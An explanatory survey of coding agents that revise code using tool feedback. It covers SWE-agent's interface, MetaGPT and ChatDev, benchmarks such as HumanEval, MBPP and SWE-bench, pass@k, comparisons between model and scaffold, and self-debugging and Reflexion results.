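# Coding agents that revise their work with tool feedback: SWE-agent, MetaGPT, ChatDev and what carries over to other problems

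## What a coding agent is and how its work is graded

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to write or change software, runs what the model has written, and returns the result to the model for another try. The scaffold, ordinary software around the model, supplies the prompt, executes the commands the model writes, records them and determines when to stop. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, define such agents more generally as systems in which a language model makes the central decisions about which actions to take toward a goal, and the outcomes of earlier actions inform later ones. In programming, those outcomes come from tools that human programmers also use. A compiler turns code into a runnable form and reports an error when it cannot. A test suite runs a program on known inputs and compares the output with the right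 answers.

Take an invented bug. A Python library has a function called `median`, which sorts a list and returns the item in the middle. A user reports that `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` returns 3 and should return 2.5. The model's first fix averages the two items around the midpoint:

```python
def median(values):
    s = sorted(values)
    mid = len(s) // 2
    return (s[mid - 1] + s[mid]) / 2
```

For the user's list this gives 2.5. The scaffold then runs the library's tests, and an existing test fails. The function used to return 2 for the list `[1, 2, 3]` but now returns 1.5, so the test runner prints `assert 1.5 == 2`. The scaffold adds that line to the model's input. It points to the case the fix overlooked, a list of odd length, which has a single middle item. The model adds a branch that returns `s[mid]` for such lists, every test passes, and the run ends.

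A model that generates code in a single attempt stops after the first of these steps. It reads the description and writes an answer, which it doesn't revise. Here, that answer would have been slightly wrong.

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) compared the two ways of working on 300 real bug reports, using the same model, GPT-4 Turbo. The model fixed 2.67% of the bugs in a single attempt, with a keyword search choosing which files went into the prompt. It fixed 11% when it could type commands into a Linux shell and read the output. That gain can't all be credited to test feedback, because an agent in a shell can also search for the right file. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the source of the bug reports, found that in almost half the tasks this type of keyword search retrieved none of the files that the human programmer had edited. But even when given exactly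 the right files, the best model tested, Claude 2, solved only 4.8% of the tasks in a single attempt.

### The loop in symbols

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop down in three short equations. At step t the agent has a history h_t. A decision function π, which in practice is the language model, maps the history to an action a_t. The environment E, meaning the computer with its files and tools, returns an observation o_t. The history then grows by both:

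a_t = π(h_t),  o_t = E(a_t),  h_{t+1} = h_t ⊕ (a_t, o_t)

The sign ⊕ means "append". In the median example, h_0 is the bug report. If one edit plus one test run counts as a single action, a_0 is the first fix and o_0 is the line `assert 1.5 == 2`. The new history h_1 contains the report, the failed fix and the failure message. The model uses this history to produce a_1, the corrected version. The model's weights are the same at both steps, so any improvement comes from the longer input. Real agents usually work in smaller steps. SWE-agent, for example, generates one short piece of reasoning and one command at a time.

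The notation slightly oversimplifies what the computer returns, which depends on the latest command and on the state of the files, which earlier actions have changed. Kim and colleagues do account for the maximum length of a model's input. When the history exceeds it, the scaffold has to cut something.

The same authors use the loop to say which tasks need an agent at all. Let R_loop be the expected success of the best policy that can act and observe, and R_single that of the best function that maps the task description straight to an answer. A task is "agentic" if

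(R_loop − R_single) / R_loop > δ

for some threshold δ that depends on the task. The two GPT-4 Turbo rates above, as rough stand-ins for the best achievable ones, give (11 − 2.67) / 11, or about 0.76. Kim and colleagues point out that the label is relative to current models. Repairing a repository needs interaction for now, and a better model might one day do it in a single pass.

### One agent or several

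A single-agent system has one such loop and one history. A multi-agent system has several loops, each with its own history, and the agents share what they have learned only through messages or shared files. Running a compiler does not add an agent, because the compiler makes no decisions. Self-reflection, where a model criticizes its own last answer before continuing, does not add one either. Kim and colleagues class it as single-agent because every decision still happens in one loop. Usage in the literature is looser. *LLM-Based Agentic Systems for Software Engineering* (Tang and Runkler, 2026) discusses refinement from compiler errors, and even a model's revision of its own earlier output, under the heading of multi-agent systems.

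Three systems from 2023 and 2024 come up often in this field, though they are not rival versions of one product. MetaGPT (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) imitates a software company. Five agents with job titles, from product manager to test engineer, turn a short description into a new program, which averaged about 251 lines in their trials. ChatDev (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also starts from a description, such as a request for a Gomoku game, and has agents in paired roles write a program of about 144 lines through conversation. All of ChatDev's roles ran on the same model, ChatGPT-3.5, but it is still a multi-agent system because the roles have separate prompts and conversations.

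SWE-agent is a single agent that does a different job. It is given an existing repository (all of a project's files) and a report of a problem with it, and must produce a patch. The repositories in its test set average 438,000 lines.

The choice between one agent and a team is independent of the choice between writing new code and repairing existing code. Teams can do repairs too. *Can Github issues be solved with Tree Of Thoughts?* (2024) describes MAGIS, a group of agents with distinct roles that plans and writes fixes for reported bugs.

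The confusion matters most when people compare scores. Hong and colleagues reported that MetaGPT solved 85.9% of the problems in the HumanEval benchmark, and Yang and colleagues reported that SWE-agent solved 12.47% of those in the full SWE-bench. These scores don't show which system is better, because HumanEval tests isolated functions a few lines long, while SWE-bench tests repairs inside large projects.

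ChatDev's main score multiplies three measures: the share of programs without placeholder code, the share that compile and run, and a similarity score between the request and the code. Qian and colleagues used these because, they argued, writing test cases for whole programs with windows and buttons is often impractical. ChatDev got 0.56 × 0.88 × 0.80, or about 0.40. None of the measures checks a program's behavior against known answers, so a program could do well on all three and still compute the wrong thing. Qian and colleagues consider such systems better suited to prototypes than to complex real applications.

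### Short functions: HumanEval and MBPP

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Each problem gives the first line of a Python function and a description of what it should do, such as add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list. The model writes the body, and an average of 7.7 tests per problem check it. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because their model had trained on a large part of GitHub, a code-sharing site that already held solutions to many published exercises.

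Earlier work often scored generated code by how closely its text resembled a reference solution, rather than by running tests. Chen and colleagues showed why this fails. Very different programs can do the same thing, and some of their model's wrong programs resembled the reference more closely than its correct ones did.

*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Mostly Basic Programming Problems, or MBPP. Crowd workers with basic Python knowledge wrote 974 short tasks, each with a reference solution (6.8 lines on average) and three tests. The standard prompt includes all three tests, unlike later benchmarks, which hide the tests from the model. The test set contains 500 of the problems, and most of the rest are for training.

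Some of the crowd workers' descriptions were vague. One asked only for the number of squares in a rectangle. MBPP's creators therefore edited and checked a subset of 426 problems by hand. On 100 problems that appear in both versions, the clearer wording raised their model's score from 63% to 79%, a large gain with no change to the model. Because there is more than one version, two "MBPP" scores may not cover the same problems. Hong and colleagues, for example, tested MetaGPT on a version with 427.

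Neither benchmark requires an agent. The description is complete, there is nothing to look up, and a good enough model can answer at once.

### Repairs to real projects: SWE-bench

SWE-bench takes its tasks from the history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Users of these projects file issues to report bugs or request features. Programmers respond with pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code, and the maintainers merge the ones they accept. Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests and kept the 11,407 that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then split each pull request into a test patch, which contains the edits to test files, and a reference solution, which contains everything else.

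The last filter ran the code. For each candidate, SWE-bench restored the project to the commit, or saved version, on which the pull request was based, added the new tests, and ran them without the human fix and then with it. It kept a task only if at least one test failed without the fix and passed with it. It also dropped tasks whose tests call functions that the human fix introduced, because nobody could guess their names. This left 2,294 tasks.

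A system under test receives the text of the issue and the old version of the project. It does not receive the new tests, though it can run whatever tests the project already had. When it has submitted a patch, the grading program restores the old version again, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs everything. Two lists of tests decide the outcome:

- **Fail-to-pass** tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. They check whether the patch resolves the issue.
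- **Pass-to-pass** tests passed both before and after. They check whether the patch has broken something that used to work.

A task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. In the example of computing a median, a new test for `[1, 2, 3, 4]` would be fail-to-pass and the old test for `[1, 2, 3]` would be pass-to-pass. The first fix would pass the new test but fail the old one. Jimenez and colleagues call this outcome "Breaking Resolved", and it counts as a failure. The resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of tasks in a single attempt with retrieved files.

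SWE-bench has two smaller versions. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks, chosen to be more self-contained and to focus on bug fixes, mainly to reduce the cost of testing. SWE-bench Verified, from 2024, aims to exclude unfair tasks, in which the issue was too vague to act on or the hidden tests required details the issue never mentioned. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that professional software developers screened tasks for clear descriptions and suitable tests, and that 500 passed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* puts the number of developers at 93, with three separate reviewers for each task.

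Verified then became the standard benchmark, and models' scores rose quickly, but it is no longer a good measure of progress. In February 2026, OpenAI reported in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that many of the tasks still unsolved had faulty tests or descriptions, and that the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The company recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise* that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are also broken.

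A resolve rate also measures the whole system, both the model and its scaffold. The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard mixes simple agent loops, retrieval systems, and systems that make several attempts and review them, so the site runs a separate "Bash Only" comparison for comparing models.

### Counting attempts: pass@k

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can yield a correct program on one try and a faulty one on the next. The metric pass@k accounts for this by measuring the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes the tests.

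The obvious way to estimate it is to generate k programs per problem and see whether any passes, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number n (200 in their experiments), count the c programs that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k programs that contain nothing but failures. Suppose a model writes ten programs for a problem and two of them pass. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 56 of those choices miss both correct programs, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The benchmark score is the average of this over all problems.

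The shortcut of computing 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67 from the success rate of 0.2 gives a biased estimate that is too low on average. It assumes that each of the five programs goes back into the pool after being drawn, so the same failure can turn up twice.

On HumanEval, Chen and colleagues' model Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The higher score depends on using the grading tests to pick out a program that works. Without those tests, a user has no way of knowing which of the hundred candidates to trust.

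For an agent that submits one patch per task, pass@1 and the resolve rate are the same number. An agent may edit the code and rerun the project's visible tests twenty times before it submits, and all of that counts as one attempt because the hidden tests run only on the final patch. Results with the same k can therefore involve very different amounts of work. Yang and colleagues' two results for GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite are both pass@1, but the cost per solved task comes to $0.13 when the model answered once and $1.67 when it worked inside SWE-agent.

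## The interface between the model and the computer

A coding agent's abilities depend partly on which commands it can use and how it receives the computer's output. SWE-agent (Yang et al.) calls these together the agent-computer interface and argues that the ordinary Linux shell is a poor one. Printing a file with `cat` or running a broad `grep` search can fill the model's input with thousands of irrelevant lines. To change several lines in the middle of a file, the agent needs a fiddly `sed` command that prints nothing, so it must run another command to check that it edited the right place. Human programmers avoid these problems by using an editor with windows and menus, which the models of 2024 could not operate well. SWE-agent gives the model ten text commands that provide some of an editor's functions, and leaves the shell available for everything else.

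### SWE-agent's commands

Three of the commands are for searching. `find_file` looks for file names, `search_dir` looks for a string in every file of a directory, and `search_file` looks for it in a single file. Each prints at most 50 results. If a search finds more than 50, the agent sees no results, only a suggestion to write a narrower query.

`open` shows a file in a 100-line window. The window numbers each line and gives the file's path, its total length and how many lines lie above and below. The agent can scroll, or jump to a line with a command such as `goto 583`. To change the file, it uses `edit` with a first line, a last line and the replacement text. The viewer then displays the changed region, so the agent can check the result without an extra step.

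SWE-agent checks each edit to a Python file with a linter, a program that looks for errors in code without running it. The linter checks only for basic faults such as syntax errors, wrong indentation and undefined names. If an edit introduces one, SWE-agent undoes the edit and prints the error, the edited code and the original code. Yang and colleagues tried leaving out parts of this message. The agent could misdiagnose its mistake when the message didn't name the error, and it was more likely to send the same command again when the message didn't show the edited code.

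The linter also constrains the order in which an agent can make edits. In one run, on a library for modeling solar power, the agent deleted an argument from the first line of a function whose body still used it, and the linter rejected the edit. An agent trying to remove that argument would have to remove its uses first or in the same edit.

SWE-agent also trims the history. It keeps the agent's reasoning and commands, along with the last five outputs in full, and replaces each older output with a line such as `Old output omitted (101 lines)`. Trimming saves tokens and removes old copies of files that the agent has since changed. The prompt contains a demonstration (the full record of one solved task) and some tips that Yang and colleagues wrote after reading failed runs.

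### One bug from report to patch

`requests` is a Python library for sending web requests. A user reported that it failed when the request method was bytes, `b'GET'`, instead of text. The function `builtin_str` turned the bytes into a string that included the letter b and the quotation marks. That isn't a valid method, and the server returned 404 Not Found.

The bug report named the file `sessions.py`, so GPT-4 Turbo, working in SWE-agent, started with `find_file "sessions.py"`. One of the two matches was in a `build` folder, so the model picked the other as the likely source. `open` showed the first 100 of its 671 lines, which didn't include the faulty call. `search_file "builtin_str"` found the name on lines 16 and 428, and `goto 428` moved the window there. The fifth command, which began with `edit 428:428`, fixed the call by replacing that line with four. The new code checks whether the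 method is bytes and, if so, decodes it into text before calling `builtin_str`.

The linter found nothing wrong. The agent then wrote and ran a short script that sent a request with the method `b'GET'`, and got status 200 (success). It deleted the script and submitted its patch after ten commands in all. The patch passed the hidden tests.

The agent's work had flaws, though. The prompt included a tip to reproduce the bug before fixing it, but the agent wrote its script only after the fix. It never ran the project's own tests. The script printed a success message whatever status the server returned, so the 200 status was the only real evidence that the fix worked. The human fix was shorter because the library already had a function for this conversion, `to_native_string`. The function's name was on line 21 of `sessions.py`, in the first window the agent opened.

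### What each part added in 2024

With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 286 of the 2,294 tasks in the full SWE-bench, or 12.47%. The best earlier system, which retrieved files and answered once, had solved 3.8%. On SWE-bench Lite, SWE-agent solved 18.0%, while the same model in a plain shell solved 11.0%.

In their summary, Yang and colleagues report a larger gain from the interface, 10.7 percentage points. They compare SWE-agent, which saw a demonstration, with a shell agent that did not and solved 7.33%. The fairer difference is 7 points, when both agents saw a demonstration. When neither saw one, the difference was 9 points, since SWE-agent then solved 16.3%.

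They also changed one part of the interface at a time:

| Part | Variant | Solved on Lite |
|---|---|---|
| – | Complete SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| Editing | `edit` without the linter | 15.0% |
| Editing | No `edit` command | 10.3% |
| Search | No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search | Results one by one | 12.0% |
| Viewer | 30-line window | 14.3% |
| Viewer | Whole file | 12.7% |
| History | All old outputs in full | 15.0% |
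| Prompt | No demonstration | 16.3% |

Removing only the edit command eliminated the entire lead over the plain shell. Agents with one-by-one search, which copied the way people step through matches in a text editor, did worse than agents with no search commands at all. They called `next` repeatedly until they had looked at every match, which used up their budget or their input length.

Six runs of the unchanged system scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, so a drop of 3 points is more than the usual variation. It's less clear how far the results apply to other models, because Yang and colleagues designed the interface around GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3 Opus solved 13.0% of Lite with the same interface, but they don't report its score with a plain shell.

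### How the runs went

From about the fifth step on, most runs settled into editing and re-running code. In 51.7% of runs on the full benchmark, the linter rejected at least one edit. An agent starting to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually getting an edit through, but after one rejection the chance fell to 57.2%. The linter kept bad code from accumulating in the file, but some agents kept submitting faulty edits until they used up their budget.

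Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the failed runs on SWE-bench Lite by cause. Strings of faulty edits accounted for 23.4% of the failures. In another 52.0%, the agent wrote a fix that was wrong or too narrow, and better commands would do little to prevent that. The labels are approximate, since GPT-4o agreed with the researchers on 87% of a sample of only 15 runs.

Successful runs averaged about 15 steps, compared with 21 for failed ones. Of the runs that solved their task, 93% finished before reaching the $4 spending limit, compared with 69% of all runs. Yang and colleagues therefore suspected that a bigger budget would improve results little. These figures aren't enough to show that, because hard bugs take longer and fail more often whatever the limit. But the pattern also appears in models newer than GPT-4 Turbo. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which presents a repaired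 version of the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark, found that the median failed run of three recent models produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the median successful one.

### Other designs of the same period

AutoCodeRover, also from 2024, lets the agent search source code by class, method and function. The agent can request a particular method of a particular class and get exactly that code, whereas SWE-agent would find a string and then open a window around it.

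Agentless replaces the agent loop with a fixed sequence, which the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) describes as locating the fault, repairing it and validating the result. The model carries out each stage, but ordinary software determines what happens next. This keeps the system from straying off task or getting stuck scrolling, but it also prevents it from going back to look at another file when a test result points there.

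OpenHands instead gave the agent more freedom. It is a general platform on which a model can run shell commands, execute Python and browse the web, and software repair is one of its several uses.

The published scores of these systems can't rank the designs because they come from different models and dates. The survey lists one comparison on SWE-bench Verified that uses the same model throughout. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, solved 52.8% of the tasks in a minimal scaffold and 63.2% in SWE-agent with its tools, so a good interface still added about 10 points at that time.

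### Back to a plain shell

The minimal scaffold in that comparison was mini-SWE-agent, which SWE-agent's developers released in 2025. It gives the model only a shell, with no file viewer, edit command or linter. It also doesn't shorten old outputs, and the run stops if the history exceeds the model's input limit.

Current models do very well with mini-SWE-agent. In February 2026, the SWE-bench team used it to test a range of models on SWE-bench Verified with the same prompt. Claude 4.5 Opus came first with 76.8%, and the rest of the top ten scored 70% or more (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). By October, scores were higher. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?* ("harness" is a common name for the scaffold), found that Claude Opus 5.5 in mini-SWE-agent solved 93.1% of 391 tasks from Verified, and 37 of the 45 tasks that human annotators had rated hardest.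 On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues measured 97.5% for Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights, in the same scaffold.

GPT-4 Turbo in a plain shell had solved 11.0% of Lite. The test sets differ, and newer models may have seen some of these bugs in training. But the rise is far larger than any effect in SWE-agent's ablations, and it happened with hardly any interface.

### The same model in different scaffolds

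A model that scores well with only a shell might score higher with a richer interface. Several groups have tested this by comparing the same model's results with both. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, matched entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and ran their own experiments. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), compared a terminal-only scaffold with Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for its own models. *SWE-Serve* (2026) made the same comparison with Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, on 53 tasks in software that serves language models to users.

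| Source | Model and benchmark | Shell only | Richer scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Verified | 52.8% | 66.4% (OpenHands) |
| Hu and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet, Verified | 64.9% | 70.4% (OpenHands) |
| CAIS | GPT-5.4 mini, Pro | 38.3% | 50.7% (Codex) |
| CAIS | GPT-5.4, Pro | 50.5% | 54.7% (Codex) |
| *SWE-Serve* | GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-Serve | 75.5% | 73.6% (Codex) |
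| *SWE-Serve* | Claude Opus 5, SWE-Serve | 75.5% | 69.8% (Claude Code) |
| Dan and colleagues | Kimi K3, Pro V2 | 97.5% | 97.7% (OpenCode) |
| Liu and Han | Claude Opus 5.5, part of Verified | 93.1% | 95.1% (Claude Code) |

On bug repair, the advantage of richer scaffolds mostly shrinks as models get stronger. Hu and colleagues saw the same pattern on 300 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. OpenCode, an open-source scaffold with file tools and automatic trimming of the history, led mini-SWE-agent by about 6 points with an older Qwen model and by 2.7 with the newest. The pattern was less consistent with DeepSeek's models. The early DeepSeek-R1 gained little from OpenCode, the middle generations gained most, and the two scaffolds scored nearly the same with the latest model.

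The Codex results for GPT-5.4 may partly reflect training, because models can adapt to particular tools during training. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on one scaffold's runs lost up to 29 points in another. In *SWE-MILE*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model once with separate search, read and edit tools and once with only a shell. The version with separate tools scored 63.8% on Verified and the shell version 62.2%. That small gap may overstate the benefit of separate tools, because part of the training reward depended on detecting which files the model had read, which was harder to do from shell commands.

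### How much is the model and how much the scaffold

Most of these comparisons ran each pairing only once, though an agent's results can vary between runs. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, then repeated runs with nothing changed as a baseline. On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of a median 13% of tasks. Swapping the scaffold also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%.

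When Liu and Han removed either the file-editing tools or the shell from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its normal score on those 45. In 2024, removing the edit command had lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by 7.7 points. But Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect even a 13-point difference no more than about half the time, so they could have missed a moderate effect. They have firmer evidence from the other 445 tasks they could score in Verified, where Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2).

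Dan and colleagues tested three models in three scaffolds and measured what explained the variation in whether a run succeeded. The task accounted for 32% of it, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. Nearly all the rest was variation between runs on the same task. The model's share is small because all three models solved most of the benchmark, and including a weak model would have raised it.

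In other tests, however, the same model performed differently depending on the scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 of 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in a generalist scaffold. *OS-Bench* (2026), which tests moving programs from one operating system to another, found that Claude Sonnet 5 solved 10 Linux tasks in SWE-agent and 21 in OpenHands. In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), which compared seven scaffolds, Hermes Agent had the highest average score with each of the three models tested.

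Part of the disagreement comes from what people compare. A scaffold that is faulty or poorly suited to the task can greatly lower a good model's score. Liu and Han report that one scaffold in an earlier comparison rose from 19.1% to 73.4% once it was properly connected to the benchmark. In their own tests, OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it did nothing when a reply hit the length limit, while Claude Code prompted the model to continue. With a DeepSeek model on the hardest tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. OS-Bench's ranking also changed from model to model, and SWE-agent ranked first with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Scaffolds can therefore have large effects, but a gap measured with one model does not reliably predict the gap with another.

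For ordinary bug repair with a strong model and a working scaffold, the model accounts for most of the difference in scores. Mini-SWE-agent's results show this fairly directly, because its interface stayed a bare shell while its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Claude 4.5 Opus.

### Where the interface still matters

Repairing a bug usually means changing a few places in a project that already works. In ProgramBench, the agent has to write a whole new project that behaves the same way as a program it can run but whose source code it can't see. Hu and colleagues found that richer scaffolds helped the strongest models most on this benchmark. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 in mini-SWE-agent and 52.3 in Claude Code, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 45.1 to 52.8.

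They then added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. Tools for reading, writing and editing files raised the two models' scores by 4.6 and 3.5 points. Helper agents made for this kind of task, for example to compare the new program's behavior with the original's, added 5.9 and 4.5 points. Compressing the history cut token use by more than half but lowered the scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because it removed requirements that the agent needed later. In 2024, by contrast, shortening old outputs had raised SWE-agent's score by 3 points. How much history to remove evidently depends on the task and on how much text the model can handle.

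Agents with more tools don't always do better on longer work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of requests on the same repository, so mistakes could carry over from one request to the next. None of the richer scaffolds completed more chains than mini-SWE-agent. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the model that fit the richer scaffolds worst, one scaffold's completion rate was 29 points lower than mini-SWE-agent's, and the rate at which the agent broke things that had worked rose from 26% to between 36% and 62%.

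Scaffolds differ most reliably in cost, though again not in a fixed order. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han paid 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in how many tasks the model solved. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash needed 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and because every step resends the history, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens despite being the lightest scaffold.

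How an agent uses its commands may matter more than which commands it has. In Dan and colleagues' runs, agents that ran tests after their last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task, with the scaffold, programming language and length of the run held constant. This correlation held for all three models, but it may arise because agents that are already close to a solution are more likely to reach a final test.

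## How error messages and test results improve code

Feedback from tools can show an agent that a program is faulty, where the fault is, and what the program should have done. The table ranks the common kinds of feedback by how much of this they reliably show.

| Feedback | Something is wrong | Where | What would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed assertion | Yes, if the test is correct | Usually not | Yes, for one input |
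| Syntax or type error | Yes | The line where the check failed | Sometimes a hint |
| Runtime trace | Only if the program crashed | The path to the crash, or the values along the way | No |
| Profiler output | No | The slow parts | No |
| Another model's review | An opinion | An opinion | An opinion |

A failed assertion ranks first because it contains a correct answer. In the earlier example of the median function, `assert 1.5 == 2` gave the right result for one list, but the model had to work out which line caused the wrong one. A compiler error includes a line number, though the actual mistake, such as a missing bracket, may be further up. A program can also compile and still compute the wrong result.

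A runtime trace lists the function calls that led to a crash. The first version of `median` crashes on an empty list, and the trace points to the `return` line but doesn't show whether the function should return nothing or raise a clearer error. Other traces record the values of variables while the program runs, and the agent has to decide whether they look right. A profiler measures how much time each function takes, so it can show that `median` spends most of its time sorting, but not whether a faster method exists.

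One sentence from a reviewing model could include the case where the fix fails (lists of odd length), the location of the fault (the last line), and the correction (return `s[mid]`). But all three could be wrong, which is why a reviewing model ranks last. Many systems combine a tool with a model. Tang and Runkler describe how the tool supplies the error message and the model explains it and suggests a change.

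### Self-Debugging

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, proposed a procedure of this combined kind, called Self-Debugging. It needs no extra training, only a prompt with worked examples:

1. The model writes a program.
2. The scaffold runs the program, on tests if there are any.
3. The model explains its own code in plain language. Some versions skip this step.
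4. The tests decide whether the program is correct. If there are no tests, the model decides by comparing its explanation with the task.
5. If the verdict is "wrong", the model receives the feedback and writes a new version, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

The loop ends when the verdict is "correct" or after ten rounds. In one worked example, the task is to write a database query that finds customers with both an "On Road" order and a "Shipped" order. The first query returns customers with either, and the explanation in step 3 makes this mismatch with the question visible. The second query looks for single orders with both statuses and returns an empty table. The third finds the two groups of customers separately and keeps the names that appear in both.

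Chen, Lin and colleagues tested several kinds of feedback on MBPP and on TransCoder, a set of 560 functions to translate from C++ to Python. These are GPT-4's results:

| Feedback | MBPP | TransCoder |
|---|---|---|
| None (first program) | 72.8% | 77.3% |
| The model's own verdict, without running tests | 76.0% | 78.2% |
| Only the tests' verdict | 78.8% | 80.9% |
| Full test results | 80.6% | 88.8% |
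| Full test results and an explanation | 80.4% | 90.4% |

Most of the gain on MBPP came from telling the model that its program was wrong, while the details of the feedback mattered far more on TransCoder. Many TransCoder errors came from differences between the two languages, which are hard to notice in the code but obvious in the output. The TransCoder scores are also inflated because the model could see all ten tests for each function, compared with one of three on MBPP.

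### Correction without outside feedback

GPT-4's gain of 3.2 points on MBPP without running any tests suggests that a model can find some of its own mistakes by rereading. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that self-review made GPT-4 less accurate on school math problems. When GPT-4 reviewed its answers and tried again, its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. When the researchers used the correct answers to stop the loop as soon as GPT-4 was right, accuracy rose to 97.5%. GPT-4 could fix some wrong answers, but it couldn't identify which answers needed fixing, so it also made some correct answers wrong.

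Criticism can also make a model's answers worse if the model accepts it too readily. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, a 2026 study, researchers told a chemistry model that its answer was wrong whether or not it was. The model abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones.

Newer general-purpose models do better on some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that revised their answers without outside help. The largest gains came on logic puzzles in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a formula holds. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check. Revision removed about 66% of the errors on average, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the puzzles. On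 harder reasoning and knowledge questions, one model changed 13% of all its answers from right to wrong. The strongest models usually gained little, perhaps because they already check their work before answering.

Stav and colleagues didn't test programming. Code probably falls between their tasks, because a model can easily check that a function returns a list but has to simulate every step to check the list's contents without running the function.

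### Reflexion

When a task comes without tests, the model can write some. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, built a loop around this idea:

1. The model writes tests from the task description, and the scaffold keeps up to six with valid syntax.
2. The model writes a program.
3. The scaffold runs the tests. If all of them pass, it submits the program.
4. If any test fails, the model writes a short note on what went wrong and what to change.
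5. The scaffold stores the note in a memory and adds it to the input for the next attempt, along with the old program and the test results.

For programming tasks the memory holds only one note.

Reflexion raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval from 80.1% to 91.0%. To find out which parts mattered, Shinn and colleagues tested variants on 50 of the hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 30 and full Reflexion solved 34. Without the written notes, the loop solved 30, the same as GPT-4 alone. With notes but no tests, it solved 26, because the model couldn't tell when to stop and damaged programs that already worked. These gains and losses are only four problems each, but the last result fits what Huang and colleagues found.

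On MBPP, Reflexion scored 77.1%, below the 80.1% of GPT-4 alone. Shinn and colleagues blame weak tests. Programs that passed all the tests the model had written were still wrong 16% of the time on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. That explains why the loop missed bugs, but not why it scored lower than GPT-4 alone, which would also have submitted a wrong first program. Tests that reject correct programs may explain the lower score. Of the MBPP programs that failed the model's tests, 59% were correct, and the loop then asked the model to fix them.

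Even the HumanEval gain may not come entirely from the model's own tests. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, point out that Reflexion also checked programs against the hidden tests before repairing them.

### Repair and fresh attempts on the same budget

A repair loop uses the model several times, so a fair comparison should let the model without repair try several times too. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* Their repair system wrote some initial programs, ran them on the task's tests, and had the model explain and repair each failure. The baseline wrote the same total number of programs, all from scratch. Both could use the full set of tests to recognize a correct program.

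On 300 problems from APPS, a benchmark that ranges from beginner exercises to competition problems, whether repair helped GPT-4 depended on how it divided its attempts between new programs and repairs. Ten initial programs with one repair each solved 1.05 times as many problems as 20 fresh programs, while two initial programs with ten repairs each solved 0.97 times as many as 22 fresh ones. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing from repair on APPS overall, but up to 34% on the competition problems. Olausson and colleagues conclude that extra attempts are usually better used on new initial programs than on repairs, because more initial programs make it more likely that at least one is close to correct.

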